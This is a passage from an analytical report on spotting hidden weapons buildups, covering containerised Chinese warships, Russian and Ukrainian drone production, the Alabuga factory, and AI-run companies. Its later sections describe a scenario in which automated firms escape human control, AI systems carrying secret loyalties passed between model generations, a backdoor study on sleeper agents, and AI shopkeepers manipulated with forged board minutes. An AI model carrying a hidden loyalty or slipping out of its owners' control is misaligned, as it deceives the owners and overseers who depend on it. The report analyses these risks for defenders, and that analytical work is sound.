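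The developer later released some evidence that the catapult works. *Could China's containerised aircraft launcher reshape rules of modern warfare?* (Liu, 2026) describes a video that the Beijing Institute of Technology posted in the summer of 2026 and then apparently deleted. In the video, three trucks line up on what looks like a runway and lock together, and a propeller-driven drone takes off from them. Another scene shows cranes or other equipment loading the modules onto the Zhong Da 79.

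A launch on land doesn't show that the system would work on a rolling deck at sea, or that it could launch the heavier jet drones seen on the ship. The photographs also don't show whether the missile tubes were loaded, which missiles they could fire, or whether the radars could guide them. The US Navy has fired a missile from a containerised launcher on a warship's deck, so the basic idea is sound, but combining launchers, radars and guns from separate containers into a working air-defence ship is much harder. It is also unclear whether the Chinese navy has ordered the system or its developers were advertising it.

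If it does work, it would undermine the conclusion from the naval treaties that disguising a warship as a merchant ship takes substantial modification. The Zhong Da 79 changed roles in days, while a new carrier takes years to build. Making the missiles, radars and launchers would be the slow part, and that could happen in factories far from any shipyard. A defender would then do better to count launchers than hulls, though launchers would be difficult to count once they were inside closed containers. A ship with large radars on its deck would still be conspicuous.

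A newer vessel shows how little a satellite image can reveal about such a ship. In late November 2026, observers noticed a three-hulled ship at Jiangnan. Rogoway (2026), in *China’s Mysterious Trimaran Is An Ultra-Modular Uncrewed Arsenal Ship*, identifies it as an uncrewed warship designed to carry containerised weapons. Its weapons bays seem to have roll-up doors, which would explain why they looked like solid structures from above. Analysts worked out its layout from a model exhibited at a Chinese arms fair, so the builder wasn't trying to keep the ship's purpose secret.

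### What outsiders can count

Analysts can use satellite images to count ships afloat and under construction, measure docks and track the expansion of yards. CSSC is spending $2.6 billion to move one yard to its base on Changxing Island in Shanghai, which will stretch for 7.7 kilometres. It is spending another $2.3 billion to enlarge its base in Guangzhou, which should then be able to build ships with a total carrying capacity of 10 million deadweight tons a year. Commercial satellite images can show the new halls and roads, but not how many destroyers the company plans to build there.

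Steel figures would give little warning of a naval buildup. Suppose a shipbuilding industry uses a million tonnes of steel a year and puts 3% of it into warships. Doubling naval construction would take another 30,000 tonnes, an increase that a few extra merchant orders could easily explain. Satellites would eventually show the extra warships. Labour records could give better warning than steel figures, because warships need much more work for their size than merchant ships do. But workers may move between merchant and naval projects, and outsiders can't see their timesheets.

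The money is just as hard to trace. Funaiole wants Congress to require regular public assessments that identify the yards building military vessels, map who owns them and, "where possible", clarify their revenue. The first two tasks look feasible, since CSIS has already done much of the work with public data. The third would probably need access to CSSC's internal accounts.

Even those accounts might not show what the new capacity is for. Chinese yards hold most of the world's orders for merchant ships, so CSSC has a good commercial reason to build more docks. But a government preparing for a long war would want the same docks.

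## Commercial drones and robots in the Russia–Ukraine war

Unlike a destroyer, a small drone costs a few hundred dollars, a workshop can assemble it from hobby parts, and it looks much the same whether it will film a wedding or hit a tank. Since February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have turned millions of these drones into weapons. Their war is a good test of how quickly a technology in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" can convert to military use, but a much poorer test of secrecy, because both states armed themselves openly.

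### From camera drones to mass production

In the first months, soldiers and volunteers used ordinary camera drones to look for targets and sometimes drop small munitions. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates that market, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept arriving through resellers and volunteers abroad. Small workshops then began making FPV drones, which hobbyists had built for racing.

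Ukraine made 3,000–5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. Output therefore doubled roughly every four months for three years. Ford needed slightly more than three years to bring Willow Run to its peak. Each drone costs $300–400, and Ukraine used them partly to make up for its shortage of shells. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones.

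Outsiders could follow much of this expansion without access to the workshops. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, used a company database to track the number of registered aerospace firms, and cites a record 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion) in the Ukrainian budget for drones made in the country. Ukraine also created a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and has to train pilots for it. A secret builder would avoid the budget line and the new branch, but would still need pilots unless software replaced them.

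The national totals are large but rough. In the table, Ukraine's totals for all drones come from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The Russian figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported by RBC-Ukraine (2026).

| Year | Ukraine, all drones | Ukraine, FPV drones | Russia, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 3,000–5,000 | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 | – | – |
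| 2024 | 2.2 million | – | – |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 3 million | about 4 million |
| 2026 | 7 million (plan) | capacity above 8 million | over 7 million (plan) |

By July 2026 President Zelensky was giving a higher figure for Ukraine, 10 million drones a year, and had set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). TechRadar cites independent analysts who expect Ukraine to produce 5–6 million that year. It puts Russian production at only 1.2–1.8 million drones of all types a year, citing Ukrainian intelligence. The General Staff's 2025 figure for FPV drones alone is more than twice the top of that range.

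Epoch AI estimates that 16 million drones were made worldwide in 2025, most of them supposedly civilian. Ukraine's 4 million and Russia's 4 million would be half of that total, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Outsiders' estimates of Russian output still differ by more than a factor of two after four years of open war, even with spies, captured equipment and public boasting to draw on. The earlier calculations about diversion assumed errors of 1–5%, but a peacetime defender whose estimates were as uncertain as these wartime ones could overlook several hundred thousand drones.

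Counting output can also miss capacity that nobody is paying to use. According to Janes, a defence information company, Zelensky said in June 2025 that Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money. It made roughly half that many in 2025. More money then arrived. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. That is an increase of about 270%, not 370%, and it measures deliveries to one agency rather than production. In a boom, idle or underused assembly lines could give someone planning a buildup the same head start, and an order might be the first visible change.

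### Parts from China

Russia and Ukraine both depend on foreign parts, many of them Chinese. China produces 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. China restricted exports of some drones and drone parts in September 2023. Since 2025, it has also tightened its controls on rare earth minerals, which are used in the magnets.

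Neither those controls nor DJI's withdrawal stopped the growth. Ukraine made at least five times as many drones in 2025 as in 2023. The restrictions may still have raised prices or delayed deliveries. Production totals can't show how many drones the two countries would have made without them.

Engines are a clearer example of how much a single part can matter. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* describes documents seen by Reuters about the Garpiya-A1, a Russian long-range attack drone. Its maker, Kupol, raised output from 2,000 in 2024 to a projected 6,000 or more in 2025 because it had a steady supply of Chinese L550E engines. Anyone who could see those shipments could have estimated Kupol's production well.

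Analysts disagree about which foreign suppliers matter most to the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russia couldn't keep up its production of Shahed-type drones without Chinese components, according to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*. But The Kyiv Independent cites an investigation by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, which found that the Geran-2 still consisted almost entirely of Western components in 2026. Both could be right, because losing even a small share of a drone's parts can stop production.

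For a defender, the usefulness of a parts record depends on who else buys the part. Orders for an engine that fits few civilian machines are fairly strong evidence of a buildup. Orders for magnets and small motors are weaker evidence, because makers of camera drones, tools and factory robots also buy them and would order more in a boom.

### Ground robots and the people who steer them

Unmanned ground vehicles, or UGVs, are at an earlier stage than drones. Ukraine's forces received nearly 15,000 in 2025, about three times as many as in 2024, The Kyiv Independent reports. Most of their recorded work is transport. UGVs take ammunition, food and water to the front and bring back the wounded, with typical loads of 200–300 kg, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026).

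Their use has grown quickly. The figures below are for logistics and evacuation missions. The November figure is from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*, and the rest are from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026).

| Month | UGV missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
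| July 2026 | 19,940 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |

Between January and August, the number of missions doubled about every four months. The number of working robots may have grown more slowly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a soldier whose unit sent one robot on 18 trips in a month. If every robot made that many trips, about 1,400 could have carried out all of August's missions. Nearly 15,000 were delivered in 2025 alone, so most must have been lost, held in reserve, used for other tasks or used far less often.

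Cargo UGVs have close civilian equivalents. A small electric vehicle that carries 200 kg across a muddy field would also be useful to a farmer or a builder, and a photograph might not show whether it was meant for military or civilian use. Armed UGVs are easier to recognise but still uncommon. In July 2026, Roman Tkachenko of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 UGVs, said that only "a very small number" had combat roles (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The Lowy Institute also mentions a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for about 45 days, but a single case is weak evidence of what most armed robots can do.

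The spread of UGVs through the army was easier to observe than the vehicles' purpose. The number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 in the first five months of 2026, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). Units also order them on an official online marketplace. This activity would leave traces in procurement records, training courses and how brigades organise supply. But a company that leased delivery robots to farms would produce similar growth without any military units to watch.

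People still do much of the work. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* describes a force without an established doctrine, in which successful units pass on what they have learned. Some operators kept sending supply robots along the same route. Biletskyi, the general who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using UGVs well could cut their need for front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026. Even if he is right, those units would still need at least 70% of their front-line infantry, plus operators and mechanics.

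A defender could therefore still learn a lot from counting trained operators, though this may not last, especially for aircraft. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukrainian drones can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators, and that Russia's V2U drones use Nvidia Jetson Orin chips to identify targets without an operator. Nvidia sells those chips for ordinary commercial robots. If the same software controlled ground vehicles, a builder could get a large force without training many people, and a defender could not tell that force from commercial robots by its chips.

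### Two unfinished halls at Alabuga

The Alabuga special economic zone is the closest thing in this war to a hidden buildup inside civilian growth. It is an industrial park near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,100 km east of the Ukrainian border. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* used satellite images to reconstruct the zone's history. Development began in 1986 and continued gradually. By late 2021 the zone covered about 50 square kilometres and had roughly 82 light-industrial, office and other facilities, finished or under construction.

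In March 2021, almost a year before the full-scale invasion, builders started a project with two halls of 38,000 square metres each in the zone's southeast corner. The outsides were largely complete by April 2022, and the images show little further work until August, when builders paved the surroundings and large lorries delivered equipment. By then Russia needed far more attack drones than it could make and had turned to Iran for the Shahed.

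Russia didn't have to build a drone factory from scratch, because it could reassign halls that were nearly finished. The decision to make weapons in them would not have changed how they looked from the outside. An analyst who looked at the zone in spring 2022 would have correctly identified two more industrial buildings without learning anything about their later use.

Iran supplied advisers, training, production equipment and components. Russia first bought complete drones, then assembled kits, and then made more and more of the parts itself (Straight Arrow News, *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran*). By July 2023 the factory at Alabuga had reportedly assembled 300 drones. CSIS thinks regular production was under way by September 2023, 13 months after the equipment began to arrive. In the Second World War, a new American aircraft plant took 18 months on average to make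 its first acceptable plane. Alabuga had a simpler product, existing buildings and another country's design, so it isn't evidence that every factory could be converted in a year.

### How outsiders found the factory

The first public warning about the Alabuga drone factory came from people rather than images of the site. The Alabuga study, which CSIS published in March 2026, dates the first press reports of a secret Russian–Iranian production deal to November 2022. According to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*, in June 2023 the White House released a satellite photograph that confirmed the factory's location, after production had begun.

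| Date | At the site | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Work begins on the halls | – |
| August 2022 | Equipment arrives | – |
| November 2022 | – | Reports of a secret deal with Iran |
| June 2023 | Production is under way | White House photograph |
| June–July 2023 | Anti-drone netting goes up | – |
| August 2023 | A covered walkway joins the halls | Reports of a plan to make 6,000 drones |
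| September 2023 | Security wall complete | – |
| December 2023 | – | First American and European sanctions |

The deal became public three months after the equipment arrived, and the location ten months after it arrived. Governments may have known earlier. Either way, the warning came quickly given how ordinary the buildings looked.

Leaked documents then provided details that photographs couldn't show. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group best known for its work on nuclear programmes, studied internal presentations and building plans that identified one hall as entirely for Shaheds and the other as partly for them. Slides examined in the institute's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024) showed that the company running the project wanted far more warheads, and deadlier ones, than Iran had originally supplied. Orders for warheads are a strong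 sign of a buildup, but outsiders saw these only because private files were leaked.

The company tried to hide the factory's purpose from its own recruits, using motorboat manufacturing as an internal cover story, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). When recruiters mentioned drones at all, they talked about the M5, a model advertised for civilian use that another company made in the same building in much smaller numbers. Because the M5 was a real product, the company could answer some questions about the site honestly, which is a small example of the problem a boom would create.

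Recruitment also made the project harder to conceal. The factory needed so many workers that it recruited students from a local technical college, young women from abroad and, reportedly, teenagers as young as 14. Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia planned to employ about 12,000 North Koreans there, as reported in Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says* (2025). Any advertisement or disappointed recruit could reveal information about the factory. By May 2026, satellite images showed 244 new accommodation buildings under construction, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026). A factory staffed by robots would not need to advertise for workers or house them.

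Other clues from satellite images are weaker evidence of a buildup. Albright, Burkhard and Cheng, in *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, studied a picture from a snowy morning in November 2023. Thick snow covered every visible building except the two drone halls, where heat from inside had probably melted it. This was good evidence that the halls were busier than their neighbours, but it didn't show what they made, which the analysts already knew from the White House and the documents. In a boom, many neighbouring factories would also be running day and night, and their roofs might be just as clear.

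The netting, walls and air defences are better evidence of a military purpose, but Russia needed them because Ukraine might attack, and a secret builder in peacetime could do without most of them. An earth-covered store beside the factory, which CSIS thinks may hold warheads, may be an exception, because explosives need safe storage even in peacetime. But the store was finished only in September 2025, two years after regular production began, and a secret builder could keep its warheads somewhere else.

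### Knowing about it did not stop it

The original contract called for 6,000 drones by September 2025. By April 2024, the plant had supplied about 4,500. CSIS reports that the plant now makes more than 5,500 a month, nearly as many as the whole contract. In October 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 10,000 long-range drones a month, including unarmed decoys, with production concentrated at Alabuga, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*.

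Sanctions began six months after the White House photograph but didn't stop the supply of parts. In September 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) noted that the vast majority of the electronics in the navigation and anti-jamming modules still came from abroad, and urged governments to make stopping that supply a higher priority. OCCRP's findings suggest that two years later the Geran-2 was still full of Western components.

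Ukraine's attacks on the Alabuga drone production site did little better. The first, in April 2024, hit a dormitory complex, and satellite images showed repairs to the roof a week later, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). The last attack to cause documented damage was in June 2025. The Insider's *Number of air defense positions around Russia’s Alabuga drone production hub rises* (2026) reports that Russia has since made Alabuga one of its best-defended sites, with 33 air defence positions by October 2026. The Moscow Times' *В «Алабуге» строят подземные цеха для производства дронов* (2026) describes satellite evidence of underground workshops there.

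In terms of the inequality at the start, recognition was fast enough but the response was not, which suggests that better monitoring alone may not be enough for a defender. But the case is unusual. Russia was already at war and under heavy sanctions, so threats that might have deterred a peacetime builder had little effect, and the plant was too far away for Ukraine to attack easily. A government that found a similar factory on its own territory could send the police.

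The knowledge still helped Ukraine prepare for the drones, even though Ukraine couldn't prevent them. Zelensky said in September 2026 that Ukrainian forces were intercepting over 90% of conventional Shaheds. Russia responded with faster jet-powered versions, and Ukraine intercepted only about 55% of those, according to *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026). UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to get from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month.

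Outsiders have studied the Alabuga factory site closely but still can't say what parts of it are for. The zone grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares*. CSIS links only about 15% of the zone's facilities to drones, mostly based on where the security wall and covered walkways were built. More large-scale construction was visible by early July 2026, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* reports that its purpose was unknown. Estimates of Russia's jet drone production range from 2,000 to 4,000 a month, though some of that range may reflect growth between estimates.

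*Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked papers from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029. Carbon fibre is also used in aircraft, cars and wind turbines, so without the papers the plant could pass for an ordinary investment in a growing industry.

### Spider's Web

Alabuga's drones fly more than a thousand kilometres through air defences to reach their targets. On 1 June 2025, in an operation it called Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, got around Russian air defences by sending much smaller drones most of the way by lorry.

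The preparation took about 18 months. Agents smuggled some 150 small drones and 300 explosive payloads into Russia, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. The SBU, quoted by Janes, said the drones went first and mobile wooden cabins followed. Euromaidan Press reports that the agents stored the drones in warehouses, hid them under the cabins' roofs and put the cabins on rented lorries. Near the air bases, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

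Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the operation targeted five bases, but one load of drones exploded on the way to Ukrainka, in Russia's far east. Ukraine says that 117 drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft and did up to $7 billion of damage, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Janes had counted 129 bombers of the three main types before the strike, though the 41 aircraft also include radar planes.

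Russia could not have detected the attack from production statistics. The 150 drones were less than 0.004% of Ukraine's drone output that year, and inside Russia they made up only a few loads of ordinary freight. A lorry carrying a wooden cabin has an obvious civilian purpose, and inspectors would have had to open the cabin's roof to find the drones. Russia missed them even though it was at war and had every reason to look for sabotage, so a country at peace would probably be even less likely to notice such cargo.

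The operation therefore weakens the assumption that an attacker needs factories' worth of equipment. A few dozen drones can do serious harm if they are launched near expensive aircraft parked in the open. The SBU had a state's money and trained agents, but a small group could also rent lorries and a warehouse. Explosives would be harder to get, because they are much more tightly controlled than drones.

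The raid fell far short of a takeover, though, and would be hard to scale up. Russia lost bombers but kept the rest of its forces, and it launched large attacks on Kyiv within days. The SBU needed a year and a half to get 150 drones into position. To do the same with 150,000, a builder would need about a thousand times as much storage and transport, and far more drivers who might look inside. A single explosion like the one on the road to Ukrainka could expose the whole operation if it happened a week before the attack.

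## Who owns and who controls: firms run by AI

Spider's Web relied on rented lorries and ordinary warehouses. A defender suspicious of such a warehouse, or of a new robot factory, would want to know who was behind it, which could mean its legal owner, the people who benefit from it, or whoever decides what it does. In a small bakery, one person may be all three. In an AI-run firm, the legal owner might be a holding company, the beneficiaries a few thousand pension savers, and the decision-maker a language model.

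Official records tend not to separate who owns a firm from who controls it. A company register lists directors and perhaps shareholders, and readers naturally assume that those people run the business.

| Question | Usual evidence | Easy way to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it in law? | Land and company registers | Someone else holds the shares on the owner's behalf |
| Who benefits? | Dividends, loans, contracts | Money passes through several companies |
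| Who decides? | Minutes, emails, instructions to staff | A figurehead signs what someone else has decided |

A state can usually build under its own name, as China does at its shipyards, so hidden ownership matters most when the builder is a small group or a misaligned AI.

### Shell companies and nominees

A *shell company* exists in law but does little or no business. It can still own land, shares and bank accounts, so a builder can own a factory through one. A *nominee* holds shares or a directorship for someone else, usually under a private contract. The register correctly names the nominee as the shareholder, but the nominee has agreed to pass on the profits and vote as instructed. Both arrangements have honest uses. For example, a company may buy land for a new plant through a shell so that the sellers don't raise their prices.

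Chains of companies also separate profit from control. Suppose someone owns 60% of company A, which owns 60% of company B, which owns 60% of a robot factory. That person is entitled to 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the factory's profits but can outvote everyone else at each level. Disclosure rules often count people as beneficial owners once they hold 25%. A rule based only on shares of profit would miss the person in charge, which is why most such rules also include a test for control.

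If the three companies are in different countries, the defender needs help from three governments. In a boom there would also be many more new companies to trace, and an AI could fill in the forms for a thousand of them almost as easily as for one.

### What ownership registers still cover

The United States tried to solve part of this problem with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The law at first required a wide range of companies to report their owners, officers and other people in control, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. The law's supporters hoped the reports would expose the abuse of shell companies.

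In March 2025 the U.S. government exempted domestic companies from reporting who owns or controls them, and a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 made the exemption permanent (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). The Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) calls the old requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, will delete the information it has collected about Americans. Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report, but only about foreign individuals.

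This leaves a large gap. The builders most likely to need it are Americans hiding the purpose of a string of factories, and they would probably use American companies, which no longer report their owners. Investigators can still demand bank and tax records, but only after they suspect a particular company. The old database would have let them search for one person's name across thousands of firms.

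The European Union has mainly lost public access to ownership records. EU law had required member states to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that rule in *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022) because it interfered with people's rights more than was strictly necessary. Within days, *Dark screen for transparency* (Maggiore and Brillaud, 2022) reported that public access was disappearing rapidly across Europe. The campaign group Open Ownership points out in its *Statement on Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgement* (2022) that the court didn't say public access was never justified.

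A 2024 EU directive partly reopened the registers to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to provide this access. European authorities never lost access, so the restrictions mainly affect outsiders. But outsiders can matter a lot, as when press reports gave the first public warning of the drone factory at Alabuga.

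Even a complete ownership register could leave a defender not knowing who decides what an AI-run firm's factory makes. Beneficial ownership rules are designed to identify human beings, so the firm's entry could truthfully name an investor who reads a quarterly summary and has never questioned a decision.

### A company with no people in it

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American law already allows a company with no human owner at all. The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of business whose owners are called members. Members can set most of an LLC's rules in a private contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

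1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it runs on, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC can own property, sign contracts and sue, although the software running it doesn't become a legal person. Nobody inside the LLC can overrule the software, but the state can still regulate or dissolve the LLC, and other people can sue it.

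Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, thinks courts would block the founder's departure. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer's broader objection is that legislators never meant to let software run companies alone, and that courts would reject such an absurd result.

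Bayern replies that a statute's definitions don't override its working rules, several of which plainly allow for companies without members. Virginia lets people create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. A model law that many states have drawn on gives a memberless LLC 90 days by default before it must dissolve, and Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even after dissolution, an LLC can spend years winding up its affairs, and software might stay in control during that time. A builder who needs three years might therefore still finish after losing the case in the second year.

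If a court insisted on members, the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Or the founder could keep human members who have no real power. In Bayern's example, an LLC pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, and any change to its rules needs 990 of them to agree. It pays 20 of them extra to promise always to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so no change can pass.

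Courts may be less accommodating than Bayern expects. In May 2026 a Delaware judge repeated that the state that charters an LLC has final authority over dissolving it, whatever the members have agreed, according to the National Law Review's *Deadlock and Dissolution of LLCs Addressed by Delaware Court of Chancery* (2026). The case didn't involve AI, but it suggests that an operating agreement won't protect a company from a state determined to dissolve it. The rules for ordinary corporations are stricter, since their managers must be natural persons, according to the law review article *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*.

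Bayern's most worrying point for a defender is that someone could set up a software-controlled company and give a false name for its member. Operating agreements are private, and founders generally don't have to file them with the state. Even if the statutes don't allow such a company, a court can't block it unless someone brings a case.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has warned that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. This seems to overstate the importance of the legal form. A misaligned AI that wanted a factory would probably do better with a human owner who was happy with the profits, because a memberless company is unusual enough to attract attention.

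### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would let AI agents operate a company, sign contracts and hold assets, with human shareholders optional. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous type of company under the bill would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it is set up. It would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

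The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable human creates the sort of gap company law exists to prevent. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), President Javier Milei replies that legal status would subject AI to the law, give victims assets to claim against, and allow a court to dissolve the company. Milei also expects AI firms to be more cautious than human ones, because bankruptcy would be a kind of death for them.

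Milei's argument works fairly well for ordinary business disputes but fails for a dangerous buildup, because a builder who expects to overpower the courts has little reason to fear bankruptcy or dissolution.

The bill would require companies that conduct their business through AI without employees to put the word "Automated" in their names, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. That would give the government a list of these companies, which could help a defender. But a dishonest firm could presumably stay off the list by hiring a few people, and the bill would also stop public registries from issuing rules that restrict what the law allows.

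Argentina hasn't adopted any of this yet. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported in August that the government's allies had revived the debate in a Senate committee. The proposal was still a bill in late September, and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. But *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) notes that these laws don't address whether a non-person can run a corporation, which is already a legal person. A bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly goes further and would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager. A company could easily get around this by giving the title to a human who approves everything the AI proposes.

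### The production web

People could also lose control of companies without anyone planning it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about a "production web". It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that rely on it negotiate faster and win more business. Other companies have to copy them or fall behind, so automation spreads upwards until it reaches the chief executive.

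Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, and together they can make almost everything they need. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would have used for an audit. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. Consumers meanwhile get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that anyone has been harmed.

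By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Unlike the robot zones in AI 2027, the production web has no central planner, and for most of the story it has no secret. A defender would therefore learn more from measuring how much these companies sell to one another than from looking for a hidden owner or a plot. If the companies sold 80% of their output inside the web, customers outside it could confirm only the remaining 20%, and the cross-checks that work well for robots and motors would cover much less of the economy. A high figure wouldn't prove anything was wrong, though, because Binder's peaceful industrial explosion also consists largely of machine makers selling to one another.

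Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the story requires the companies' AI systems to fail their own shareholders. An AI that really tried to do what the owners wanted would warn them that they were losing control. This seems right, and it means better alignment would remove much of the danger. But Critch's point about competition still partly holds, because shareholders who got the warning might be afraid to slow down while their rivals kept going.

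### One hidden master for many firms

In a University of Oxford (2016) law blog post, legal scholars suggested that autonomous systems could become so useful that people would grow complacent and leave them in charge of companies. Programmers might then be the only people with real influence over those companies, and company law contains few rules about programmers.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more sinister version. An AI with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its users and obey the law, but covertly advances the interests of one person or small group. The head of an AI company might be able to plant such a loyalty during training. This would be easier once AI systems did most of the company's research, because fewer employees would be able to notice. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to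 the next by helping to train it. Governments, armed forces and businesses would install the systems without knowing about the loyalty.

A secret loyalty would be close to the worst case for a defender who traces ownership. Imagine 200 companies that each make 5,000 robots a year and use the same AI to manage their factories. Their owners are honest, their accounts are in order and no money flows between them. If the AI is secretly loyal to someone else, that person could control a million new robots a year without owning any of them. The only visible link between the companies would be their software supplier, and that would be weak evidence because a popular product would have thousands of customers in a boom.

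Some experiments suggest that hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible. In Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training against examples that triggered it sometimes taught the model to hide it better. The planted behaviour was still much simpler than plotting secretly for years on someone's behalf, which would require an AI to judge when to act rather than respond to an obvious trigger.

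Investigators have some chance of finding a hidden objective. In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, researchers gave a model such an objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A foreign government is in the same position as the fourth team, and so is a factory owner who rents an AI over the internet.

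### AI shopkeepers

All of this assumes that AI can run a business. Several experiments have tested that, though with shops and vending machines rather than factories.

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and talked to customers through the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge.

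Claudius was good at finding suppliers for odd requests but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius didn't accept. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. After one employee requested a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

The shop did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, but this AI approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans onion futures.

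The Wall Street Journal tried a similar shop in its newsroom, where reporters talked the AI into giving away a games console. One reporter presented forged board minutes suspending the AI chief executive's powers, and the AIs accepted them. So someone may be able to take over an AI-run firm without owning a share of it or planting a loyalty in its software, and no ownership register would record the change in control.

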